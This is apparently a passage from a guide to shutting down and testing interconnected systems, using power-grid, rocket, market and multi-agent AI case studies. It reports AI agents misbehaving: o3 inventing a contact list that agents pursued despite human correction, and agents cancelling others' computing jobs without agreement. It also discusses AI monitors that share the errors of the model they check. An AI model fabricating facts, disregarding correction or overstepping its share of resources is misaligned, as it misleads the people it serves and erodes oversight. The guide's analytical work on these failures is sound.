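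Between 12:03 and 12:22, the grid went through two episodes of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung back and forth. Operators calmed them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain, but these measures also raised the voltage, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the final report. By 12:32 the oscillations had died down and the voltage was still within the usual European limit. The remaining events, which ended in the blackout, took less than 90 seconds.

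| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut their output, and smaller wind and solar plants cut theirs or disconnected | About 500 MW and 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking wind and solar plants with it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnected in five provinces | 928 MW |
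| 12:33:18 to 12:33:21 | Voltage rose sharply in southern Spain and then in Portugal, and many more plants disconnected | Not stated |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had all disconnected | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected, and the grid collapsed | |

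The three main losses before the final surge totalled 2,010 MW and happened within about 21 seconds. By the end, Spain had lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was all the power they were using at the time.

#### Why each disconnection raised the voltage

An alternating-current grid carries reactive power as well as the power that lights lamps and turns motors. Reactive power flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many of the Spanish plants were absorbing it, which helped hold the voltage down.

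Most renewable plants, though, absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage, so they absorbed less when they generated less. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate that the first reduction of about 500 MW cut reactive power absorption by roughly 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 MVAr when it disconnected.

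Each plant had a relay that disconnected it when the voltage got too high for its equipment. This protected the plant, but the plant then stopped absorbing reactive power from the grid, so the voltage rose at the remaining plants and their relays operated in turn. These protective disconnections spread like an overload, because each one made conditions worse for the plants still connected.

Some relays operated too early. The panel found protection settings below the required limits, and some plants disconnected instantly when they should have waited for a brief voltage rise to pass. At least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements. Some relays also measured the voltage inside the plant's own network, away from its connection to the main grid. Near Granada, the voltage was too high on the relay's side of the transformer. An operator watching only the main grid would have had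 no warning, because the voltage there was 417.9 kilovolts just before the disconnection, below the usual European maximum of 420.

Correct settings might not have been enough either. Spanish rules sometimes allowed the main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, but required some generators to stay connected only up to that same voltage. This left little or no margin between an acceptable voltage and one at which a plant could disconnect.

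#### Why load shedding could not help

As generators disconnected, the supply of power fell below demand and the grid's frequency dropped. This triggered automatic load shedding, which disconnects blocks of customers until supply and demand balance again. The panel found that the scheme worked as designed in both countries. But it was the wrong remedy, because the high voltage had caused the shortage.

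Disconnecting customers probably made the high voltage worse. Customers' equipment and heavily loaded lines both absorb reactive power, so disconnecting customers removes some of that absorption directly and some by lightening the load on the lines. EPRG (2026), an energy research group at the University of Cambridge, concludes that load shedding therefore tended to increase the voltage. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, makes the same point about grids in general. Two Spanish electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review, but on this point it agrees with the panel, whose diagram of causes includes a further loss of absorption by customers and generators.

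In July 2021, load shedding was part of the response when Spain was cut off from France, and the peninsula did not black out. The same measure can help in one incident and harm in another, even if both start with a falling frequency. An owner who relies on an emergency measure should write down which mechanism it is meant to stop and check whether it would make any of the others worse. For example, an insurer whose Payer is having problems could send more claims to staff, but not if the staff are already overloaded.

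#### Whether anything could have stopped it

Spain could have absorbed more reactive power with its shunt reactors, large coils installed for this purpose. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pushed the voltage down, and had to reconnect them by hand. According to the panel, manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, and only equipment that responds automatically could have limited the voltage rise. Its simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

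Albustami and colleagues have since used simulations of four grids, one of which reproduces the Iberian mechanism, to study whether controls can act before protective relays disconnect plants. The available controls could protect every plant when the relays waited at least 0.16 seconds, but when the relays acted within 20 milliseconds, no control could respond in time to save some plants. Across 108 dangerous events, simulated with relay delays of 0.16 seconds and one second, plants disconnected 1,363 times without intervention. With the right automatic response, no plants disconnected within the two seconds simulated.

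In one test grid, a plant's relay began counting down to disconnect the plant as soon as a large customer disconnected and the voltage rose above the relay's limit. When nothing responded, the relay cut off the plant, and nine more plants followed. Absorbing an extra 48 MVAr brought the voltage down 28 milliseconds before the countdown ended, and all ten plants stayed connected. These results depend on relays that cancel their countdown as soon as the voltage falls back to the limit. Many relays cancel only after it falls somewhat further, and a difference of 2 per cent can change the reserve needed as much as the delay does.

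Someone planning a shutdown should compare how long each dependent system waits before protecting itself with how long it takes to restore what that system needs. If a program gives up after 30 seconds without an answer and switching to the backup takes two minutes, the backup will come too late. The owner can lengthen the wait, make the switch faster, or start the backup before the shutdown.

#### Many causes together

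The panel concluded that several factors combined to cause the collapse and that none would have caused it alone. They included the oscillations and the measures taken against them, plants that did not respond to voltage, manually operated reactors, protection settings that were too tight, and small solar installations that nobody could monitor.

The companies involved stressed different factors. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, blamed plants that had disconnected when they should not have and conventional generators that had failed to absorb enough reactive power. In its review for the electricity companies, EPRI pointed out that unusually few large generators able to control voltage were running that day, and that operators had made more than a hundred manual switching actions during the morning. The panel's account is consistent with most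 of this. The panel found that several conventional generators often failed to match the required reactive power, but it did not assign liability or rule on whether they had broken the rules. It also could not explain some of the early disconnections, because the plants' owners had no recordings of them.

The blackout also showed the kind of loop that Buldyrev and colleagues modelled. Voice communications failed at some generators and local network operators, which slowed efforts to restore power. The panel recommended communications that can run for at least 24 hours without the public telephone network.

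Operators had checked that morning that the grid was "N-1 secure", meaning it could survive the loss of any single component. The five servers carrying 80 requests each would pass the same check. Red Eléctrica says, correctly, that the events of 28 April went far beyond what this standard covers, but several of those events were connected, and each made the next more likely. An owner who checks only what happens when one system stops while everything else works normally will miss such combinations. The insurer should also ask what would happen if it stopped the Reader on a day when many staff were ill, or when the Payer already had a backlog.

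## Test the combination as well as the parts

An owner who has worked out how a stop should spread has only a prediction. The available evidence is usually test results for each system on its own. Safety is an emergent property of the combined systems, so those results can't show how the systems will behave together, or how the rest will behave after one stops.

### Why a pass does not carry over

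Anyone testing a single system has to choose its inputs and surroundings, even if only by leaving the other systems out. Kroll and colleagues point out that a component counts as correct when it meets its specification under the conditions its testers assumed. The test result is therefore only as reliable as the testers' guesses about where the component will be used.

In a system of systems, though, other systems supply those inputs and make up much of those surroundings, and they change both. For example, a provider may update a model, or another team may correct its data. A system can also change its own inputs, because people react to its decisions. If the Payer pays small claims with few questions, dishonest customers will learn to send small claims. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives this effect as one reason why checking components cannot replace checking the whole.

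Passing a test shows that a system works under the test's conditions, but the connected system may meet different ones. It may still work well under those, but the test does not show that it will.

According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 needed no further evidence because it had performed well in a military tanker. In the 737, the subsystem differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

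AI agents can alter one another's surroundings within minutes. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes how Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name when o3 asked it to look up the list. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents searched for it for four days, although people kept telling them there was no list. Someone testing one of these agents alone would have had no reason to include an empty file left by another agent.

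Two recent proofs show that testing each part more thoroughly can't close the gap in general. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a system unsafe if any of its agents ever requests a program from a forbidden set. It constructs two agents that never make such a request on any input when run alone, but do when run together, so even a complete test of each agent by itself would miss the problem.

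*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves something similar about abilities. If a forbidden result requires two abilities and each of two agents has a different one, neither agent can reach it alone but the pair can. Suppose one of the insurer's programs could change a customer's bank details and another could release a payment. Neither could send money to a thief without the other. Companies have long split such duties between employees for this reason, but the split fails if one program carries out every request from the other.

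Both proofs show only that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. They give no indication of how often it happens.

### When a pass does carry over

Engineers build dependable systems from parts they have tested separately, and an aircraft would be very hard to build any other way. This works when the parts affect one another only through narrow, well-defined interfaces, and when the other parts guarantee the conditions each part relies on.

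An assume-guarantee contract makes these conditions explicit by stating what a part assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees as long as the assumption holds. If the incoming claims satisfy the Reader's assumption, A₁, the Reader delivers its guarantee, G₁. If G₁ implies the Payer's assumption, A₂, then that assumption also holds, and the Payer delivers its guarantee, G₂. Nobody has to test the two together for G₂, provided each keeps its contract and nothing else affects them.

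Loops need more care, because if the Reader's guarantee depends on the Payer's and the Payer's depends on the Reader's, the reasoning is circular. Engineers can fix this by showing that both guarantees hold at the start, and that each part keeps its guarantee for one more step whenever the other has kept its own so far.

A modular safety case applies the same idea to a whole safety argument. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In a modular one, each part has its own argument, which lists the claims it relies on from the arguments for other parts. Someone who replaces the Reader can then rewrite the Reader's argument and check that the claims other parts rely on still hold, without redoing the argument for the whole line.

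The nearest common practice among builders of AI agents is the structured handoff, in which one agent passes another a form with fixed fields instead of a paragraph. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney. If the chatbot passes on the request as prose, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot uses a form, the fields for departure airport and class of travel are empty, so the booking agent stops and asks for the missing details.

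Forms do less to ensure that companies interpret an entry the same way or that the entry is correct. A program can check that a field called "deadline" contains a date, but two companies may disagree about what has to happen by that date. It can also check that a claim amount is a number below the policy's limit, but it can't check whether the Reader copied the right number.

Machine learning makes contracts harder to write. A contract for a trained model has to assume that new inputs will resemble the training data, and no simple check can establish that. The guarantee is usually an error rate, which may differ for the inputs another system sends. The provider of a hosted model may also change it after the customer has tested it. An insurer can enforce a contract about the format of the Reader's output by rejecting anything that breaks it, but needs other evidence that the content is right.

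### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Systems that are fair separately can also be unfair in combination. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, use a definition of fairness that requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Let p(u) and p(v) be the chances that two people, u and v, receive a yes. Let D(u, v) measure how much they differ in ways relevant to the decision, from 0 for no difference to 1. The system is fair if the gap between p(u) and p(v) is never larger than D(u, v).

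Suppose a website has space for one advertisement. One advertiser offers jobs and another sells household goods. Whenever both bid to reach the same visitor, the seller of household goods wins.

Anna and Ben are equally qualified, so the job advertiser bids for each with a probability of 0.8. That is fair. Anna has just had a baby and is likely to buy more, so the household advertiser bids for her with a probability of 0.9 and for Ben with a probability of 0.3. That is fair too if, as shoppers, they differ by at least 0.6. But each sees the job advertisement only when the household advertiser does not bid:

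- Anna: (1 − 0.9) × 0.8 = 0.08
- Ben: (1 − 0.3) × 0.8 = 0.56

Ben is seven times as likely as Anna to see the job, although both advertisers behave fairly. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no rule for ties prevents this in general. For any two tasks in which people differ, some fair classifiers become unfair when they compete. They also cite studies in which a real job advertisement meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers were competing for some of the same people.

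Neither advertiser could have found this by testing its own system. If the household advertiser withdrew, Anna and Ben would both see the job with a probability of 0.8, and the unfairness would disappear. In other arrangements a withdrawal could create unfairness, so retiring one system may change how fairly another treats people, even if the other system stays the same.

Even a single classifier that treats groups equally on average can produce unequal outcomes when it is used more than once. Suppose a college admits every applicant from group B with a probability of 0.75. In group A, it admits half of the applicants for certain and the other half with a probability of 0.5, so the average is also 0.75. If everyone applies to two colleges that use this classifier, the chance of at least one acceptance is 0.9375 in group B but averages 0.875 in group A.

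Some combinations do preserve fairness. For example, the website could toss a coin to choose an advertiser before either looks at the visitor. Anna and Ben would then each see the job with a probability of 0.4. Neither advertiser would have to change its system, but the site would show fewer advertisements. Dwork and Ilvento also show that parts that look unfair can form a fair whole, so someone who tests only the parts can wrongly conclude that the whole is fair or that it is unfair. Darius and colleagues make the same point about good and bad behaviour in general.

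### Systems that make the same mistakes

The weak point in the claims line is an error rate. Suppose the Reader misreads 2 per cent of claims, and each misread claim leads to a bad payment unless the Monitor catches it. The insurer tested the Monitor on errors its engineers planted, and the Monitor missed 5 per cent of them.

| Per day | Misses are independent | The shared model links the misses |
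|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims the Reader misreads | 200 | 200 |
| Share of those the Monitor misses | 5% | 60% |
| Bad payments that get through | 10 | 120 |

The second column is possible because both systems call the same hosted model. If the model misreads a handwritten 7 on the claim as a 1, it may well make the same mistake when it checks the payment. The Reader's error rate is still 2 per cent, and the Monitor would still miss only 5 per cent of the planted errors. The insurer needs to know how often the Monitor misses the errors that the Reader actually makes, which neither test measured.

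Staff could find out in about a day by rereading 1,000 claims chosen at random. They should find about 20 that the Reader got wrong. The Monitor should have missed about one of those if the misses are independent, and about 12 if the 60 per cent figure is right. Twenty errors are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to tell these two cases apart. The check would use most of the staff's daily capacity of 1,200 claims, so the insurer should not plan it for a day when the staff are also the fallback.

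Buying the Monitor's model from another company would help less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33 per cent. On another set, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

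Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models of similar size. But accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

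The Monitor's 60 per cent in the table is invented and separate from this figure. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, so their figure can't be used to predict how often a checker will miss an error. But they also tested models as judges, and each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

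More recent models still share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one. The comparison puts voting at a slight disadvantage, because the weakest model's vote counted as much as the best one's. Even so, if the mistakes had been independent, the other models would have outvoted most of them.

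A checker that works from different evidence is a better safeguard. The Monitor could check the original claim instead of the Reader's summary of it. Fixed rules could also catch some errors, such as a payment above the policy's limit, without a model.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines how teams of agents fail at ordinary tasks. It uses 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks, the software developers use to build such teams. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent. Human experts helped develop a list of 14 kinds of failure, which a language model then used to label the records.

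Of the failures, 44.2 per cent were labelled as problems with the system's design, such as agents disobeying their instructions. Another 32.3 per cent arose between agents, for instance when one withheld information or failed to ask for clarification. The remaining 23.5 per cent were failures to check the work properly. So only about a third clearly came from interaction between agents, and better individual agents would prevent many of the rest. Even so, adding a check on the overall goal improved task success by 15.6 per cent.

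Checking has remained a weak point with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to agents that diagnose faults. Agents using Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, made verification errors in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident forecast because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. According to that paper, it is feasible to predict from a team's design which kinds of failure are likely. This would help testers decide where to look first, but the idea rests on a few case studies so far.

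None of these results separates the effect of working in a group from the difficulty of the task, but Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen come closer in *Worse Together* (2026). They chose requests that current models could handle one at a time, then made the requests compete for something scarce. In each of 77 scenarios, they compared one agent serving everybody (the coordinator) with a team in which each agent served one person. They normally ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

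In one setting, agents acting for 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, agents tried to get corrections into shared software before a deadline. In a third, agents acting for urgent patients sought appointments at a fully booked clinic. Success there meant seeing the urgent patient in time and rebooking whoever lost a place.

| Setting | Model | Coordinator | Team whose agents can exchange messages |
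|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software deadline, share of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls, share of successes | Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| | GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |

Teams that shared a computing budget but could not exchange messages reached only 7 per cent of the best value with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5's teams did better without messages. Adding a channel between systems therefore also needs testing.

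The failures would have been hard to predict from one agent's behaviour. In teams of four, 82 per cent of GPT-5.6-sol agents took some action on their jobs, but only 25 per cent did in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. In the clinic, Opus 5's team sometimes missed a patient whose facts were spread over several calls. In 80 per cent of those cases, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

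Most of these problems could be fixed once somebody had noticed them. Three added instructions, including a rule to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments, raised the success rate of Opus 5's clinic teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the coordinator. The fixes differed between settings, so an owner can't simply copy them.

An insurer's own systems are meant to share a goal, so they are more like the teams that Cemri and colleagues studied. The competing agents in *Worse Together* are more like systems that belong to different companies.

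### Decide what to test with a hazard analysis

A tester can't try every combination, so the first job is to find the ones that could do serious harm. STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, does this in four steps. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out those steps for AI systems. On the claims line, they would run as follows.

**1. Define the losses and hazards.** The insurer decides that it can't accept paying money it does not owe or leaving customers without money they are due. It then identifies the hazards, which are states of the line that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that the Payer is paying claims based on wrong facts. The corresponding constraint is that the Payer must not pay on wrong facts.

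**2. Draw who controls what.** The diagram should include people as well as programs. It shows commands going one way and feedback coming back. A claims manager sets the Payer's rules and can pause it. The Payer instructs the bank and refers claims to staff. The Monitor reports suspicious payments to the manager.

**3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.** STPA considers four possibilities for every command. For the manager's command to pause the Payer, the insurer might write:

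| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The Payer is paying misread claims and the manager lets it run |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The manager reacts to a false alarm on a day when the staff already have a backlog |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The manager pauses the Payer just after it has sent the day's instructions to the bank |
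| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The manager restarts the Payer before anyone has corrected the misread claims |

**4. Work out why it might happen.** Suppose the manager lets the Payer run, believing that all is well after seeing no alarm from the Monitor. The Monitor may have made the same mistake as the Reader. It may be off for maintenance, so it would raise no alarm even if something were wrong. Or it may have sent an alarm to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends.

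The command can go wrong without any component breaking, so a list of component faults would miss some of these cases. The analysis also leads to tests and repairs. For example, the Monitor should send a regular signal that it is working, and somebody should switch it off in a trial to see whether the manager notices.

STPA can take modest effort. Mylius reports a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. If they had done the analysis at the outset, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the method doesn't estimate probabilities, and it covers only what the analysts put in the diagram. A company that left the hosted model out of the diagram would miss the most important cause of the Monitor's silence.

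### Inject faults and remove parts

Fault injection means deliberately introducing an error to see how the other systems respond. Reid and colleagues recommend doing this wherever work passes from one system to another. The faults they list include damaged or delayed outputs, contradictory tool results and missing agents. The tester then sees whether the whole system contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers from it.

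The insurer would do this on a copy of the claims line, with a program standing in for the bank. Between the Reader and the Payer, a tester could:

- leave the accident date blank
- deliver the same claim twice
- hold back an hour's claims and then release them together
- replace the amount with a plausible but wrong one

The last is the most revealing, because the input is wrong but looks right. Some of the wrong amounts should come from the Reader's real mistakes. If engineers invent them all, the test will have the same flaw as the Monitor's 5 per cent figure.

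The tester should decide beforehand what counts as a failure, such as any payment without a valid fraud rating, and then check the payments themselves as well as counting error messages. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for teams of agents, found that faulty runs often finished without any error signal. Models used to judge the same runs afterwards also gave conflicting accounts of what had gone wrong, so a person should review at least a sample.

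Human reviewers need testing too. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the work that reviewers approve. For errors from past work, the tester can compare what reviewers catch under normal pressure with what they catch with plenty of time. The claims staff might catch nearly every planted error on a quiet morning and far fewer when the Payer has stopped and a day's claims are waiting.

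Removing one system at a time is the most direct rehearsal for a shutdown. This test runs on a copy and shows how known dependents respond, while a trial outage on the live system is used to find unknown ones. The tester writes down the effects expected from the map, switches off one part and compares the results. The claims line needs at least five removal tests, one each for the Reader, the Fraud Scorer, the Payer, the Monitor and the hosted model. The hosted model needs its own test because removing it stops the Reader, the Payer and the Monitor at once, and switching them off separately would not show the combined effect. To learn anything from removing the Monitor, the tester must also plant errors.

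*Worse Together* includes an accidental removal test. The software running the clinic experiment retired any agent that sent five empty replies in a row, which often happened to GPT-5.6-terra in teams without messages. Across 36 of the 60 runs where patients' facts were spread over several calls, a total of 75 calls went to agents that had been retired. The callers included at least 63 urgent patients who were calling back, and none of them got an appointment in time. The calls went unanswered because nothing redirected them to a working agent.

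### Build up to real conditions

Reid and colleagues advise following tests on a copy with a staged move to more realistic conditions, beginning with few agents and a limited set of permitted actions. The insurer could start by replaying last month's claims with no real payments. It could then let the line handle 100 real claims a day, with staff checking every payment before it goes out, and later 1,000, which is close to the most the staff could check. The last stage would be the full 10,000, with staff checking a sample.

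Each stage has to last long enough for slow problems to appear. Agents that adapt to one another may drift over many rounds, and a loop in which customers learn what the Payer lets through could take months. Small stages also miss problems that appear only at high volume. A line that handles 1,000 claims a day may still overload the bank connection at 10,000, so the insurer should test heavy traffic separately on the copy.

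The insurer should also include the stop itself at every stage. If it practises pausing the Payer with 100 claims in progress, it will learn cheaply whether the pause works. (Checking a replacement against the system it replaces is a separate test.)

### Where testing the whole falls short

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, but they acknowledge that current methods do this poorly. It is often unclear where the system ends. Agents and the links between them may change during use, and the environment they share also needs testing. The insurer can put a stand-in for the bank in its copy, but the stand-in will contain only the rules the insurer knows about. It will lack the bank's fraud controls, for example, unless somebody asked about them.

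The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of parts. Five parts can be off in 31 combinations, which is manageable, but twenty can be off in more than a million. Since agents may behave differently each time, one run per combination isn't enough. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens in fewer than 1 run in 100, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure. Testing just the 190 pairs among twenty parts would take 57,000 runs.

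Theoretical results don't make testing a combination much easier. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* shows that, for the limited agents it considers, a tester could settle whether a team is safe on a given input by watching it for a fixed number of steps. But that number grows exponentially with the number of agents. If one agent required 1,000 steps, two would require a million and three would require a billion.

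Test results also go out of date, because agents adapt to one another and to their surroundings. An owner should therefore record the version of every part in a test, and repeat at least the most important cases when any part changes. If one part is a hosted model, the owner needs to know when the provider has changed it.

When the parts belong to several organisations, no single owner can assemble them all. Reid and colleagues suggest that the organisations agree to test their systems together in a shared environment, and projects to build such environments have begun. An organisation without willing partners can simulate the missing systems, perhaps with copies of its own agent. Reid and colleagues warn that this is less realistic, because it depends on guesses about how the other organisations built their systems.

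Given these limits, spending on simplifying the combination may achieve more than spending on further tests. Reid and colleagues advise developers to ask whether a task needs an autonomous agent at all, or whether a fixed sequence of steps would do. If the Payer could only pay, refer or wait, and rejected any claim with a missing field, the insurer would have far fewer cases to test. Improving the parts also helps. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a chain of three agents in which a flawed plan from the first agent was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the errors they received.

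## Decide what the system should do when it is off

The owner of a system should decide in advance what its dependents will receive while it is off, whether that is an error message, no response, or something else.

### Five ways to be off

An owner has five main options and can combine them in a single shutdown. For the Payer, they would work like this:

| What the Payer does | What speaks for it | Whom it harms |
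|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | It ends any damage the Payer is doing | Customers with half-finished payments, and the staff who must find out how far each one got |
| Finishes the work in hand and accepts no more | It leaves few loose ends | Customers with new claims, and the insurer if the Payer is faulty |
| Continues with reduced function | The safest or most urgent work goes on | Customers whose claims fall outside the limits |
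| Holds its last output | Other programs need no changes | Anyone who acts on the output after it has stopped being true |
| Hands over to a fallback | Work continues without the Payer | Everyone who was already relying on the fallback |

An immediate stop makes sense when every further action could do damage, for instance if the Payer has begun sending money to thieves, but it leaves work half done. In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, Lee imagines a bank customer abroad who is checking a suspicious transaction with an AI assistant when the model behind it becomes unavailable. Unless the assistant has saved its progress, nobody at the bank can continue from where it stopped.

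Finishing the work in hand, which engineers call draining, avoids this problem but takes as long as the slowest task. A claim waiting for a customer's photograph could stay open for weeks, so the owner needs a deadline after which unfinished work goes to a person. Draining is a bad choice when the system is making mistakes, because a faulty Payer would keep making wrong payments until its queue was empty.

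Reduced function helps only if the reduced version can work without whatever is unavailable. A Payer that handles only small claims still calls the hosted model, so it can't work when the model is down. A fixed rule that advances a set sum to any policyholder whose home has burned down would need no model.

Holding a system's last output is the easiest option for the systems that depend on it, but also the most misleading. Yesterday's exchange rate may be close enough to use for a day, but a fraud rating calculated for an earlier claim is useless for a new one. A held value should carry its date and an expiry time so that other programs can stop using it when it expires.

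### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

When a fault occurs, a fail-safe system enters a harmless state, usually by stopping. Railway engineers build signals to show red when a circuit fails. A fail-operational system, such as an airliner's flight controls, has to keep working after a fault because stopping would be dangerous.

Some systems need to be fail-operational only for a while. A driverless car on a motorway must keep steering after a fault until it reaches the hard shoulder, and then it can stop. Fail-operational design costs more because it needs a backup that is ready to take over and must not fail for the same reason as the system it replaces.

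The Payer is hard to classify because stopping it prevents wrong payments immediately but gradually leaves customers without money they are due. A stop may therefore be safe for a few hours but harmful after a few days. The harm will come sooner for a family in a hotel after a fire than for a driver with a scratched door.

A state that is safe for one part of a system can be unsafe for the whole. For example, Spanish power plants disconnected to protect their equipment, which raised the voltage on the rest of the grid. The same problem has occurred in a rocket, a stock market and a fleet of taxis.

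### Ariane 501

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, after both of its guidance units had shut themselves down. These units measured the rocket's orientation and movement for the main computer, which steered. One was active and the other was a backup with identical hardware and software. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the official inquiry board, gives this sequence:

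1. About 37 seconds after the ignition command, a value related to horizontal velocity exceeded a limit in the backup unit's software, and the unit stopped.
2. The active unit stopped 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the main computer had nothing to switch to.
3. The active unit sent diagnostic information, which the main computer read as flight data.
4. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

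The excessive value came from a routine for aligning the units before launch. The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but engineers had left it running for about 40 seconds because the older Ariane 4 used it that way. It should have been off by then, and its failure stopped a function that the rocket needed in flight.

The error alone would not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required a unit with any such error to report it, save a record and shut down its processor. That was reasonable for a random hardware fault, since the other unit would probably still be working, but it made no sense for a design error that both units shared. Neither unit could restart in flight, because the rocket's orientation is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown.

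The board concluded that both units were still working when they switched off and could have kept sending their best estimates. It recommended that sensors never stop sending "best effort data", and that engineers consider confining an error to the task where it occurs. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, disputed the board's diagnosis of a software failure and blamed the engineering of the system as a whole. The shutdown rule partly supports his view, because the supplier built the units to shut down as the specification required.

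Best-effort data suits a dependent system that can't wait and has no alternative, such as a rocket in flight. It would not suit the Payer, because the Payer might pay the Reader's best guess at an illegible amount, whereas leaving the claim until the next day would do little harm. A system that sends estimates should label them and make its error messages impossible to mistake for data.

### The Flash Crash

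On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. About 8,000 shares fell by between 5 and 15 per cent, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Investors were already nervous when Waddell & Reed, an investment company, started selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts whose value followed a share index. Its automated program took account of trading volume but not price or time, the trade magazine Financial Planning reported.

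As prices fell, many automated trading systems paused. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the reasons firms gave to the official investigation. Some worried about getting stuck with holdings they did not want, or about whether their systems could handle the volume. Some also feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, because so many kinds of securities were falling at once.

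Each of these pauses was a sensible precaution for the firm concerned, but together they removed most of the buyers and, with them, the market's liquidity, the ability to trade quickly at close to the current price. Some trades went through at a cent and others at $100,000, because once the real offers had gone, the best quotes left were stub quotes, which dealers post far from the market price to meet a duty to quote and do not expect anyone to accept. An owner who replaces a stopped system's output with a dummy value takes a similar risk.

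The recovery began with another pause, when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Slides by the two American market regulators, the SEC and CFTC (2010), date the rebound from that moment. The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the rebound, but it plausibly may have, because an exchange's pause stops and restarts buyers and sellers together, whereas other firms' sell orders keep arriving when only one firm pauses.

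Owners whose systems do the same job should check whether those systems would all pause under the same conditions. If so, the owners can set different limits for pausing, or agree to pause the systems together and hold back incoming work.

Some trading firms switched to manual trading as their fallback, but their staff could follow only a few securities while trading volume rose nearly tenfold.

### Waymo's taxis in San Francisco

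On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights at major junctions. Videos showed several Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

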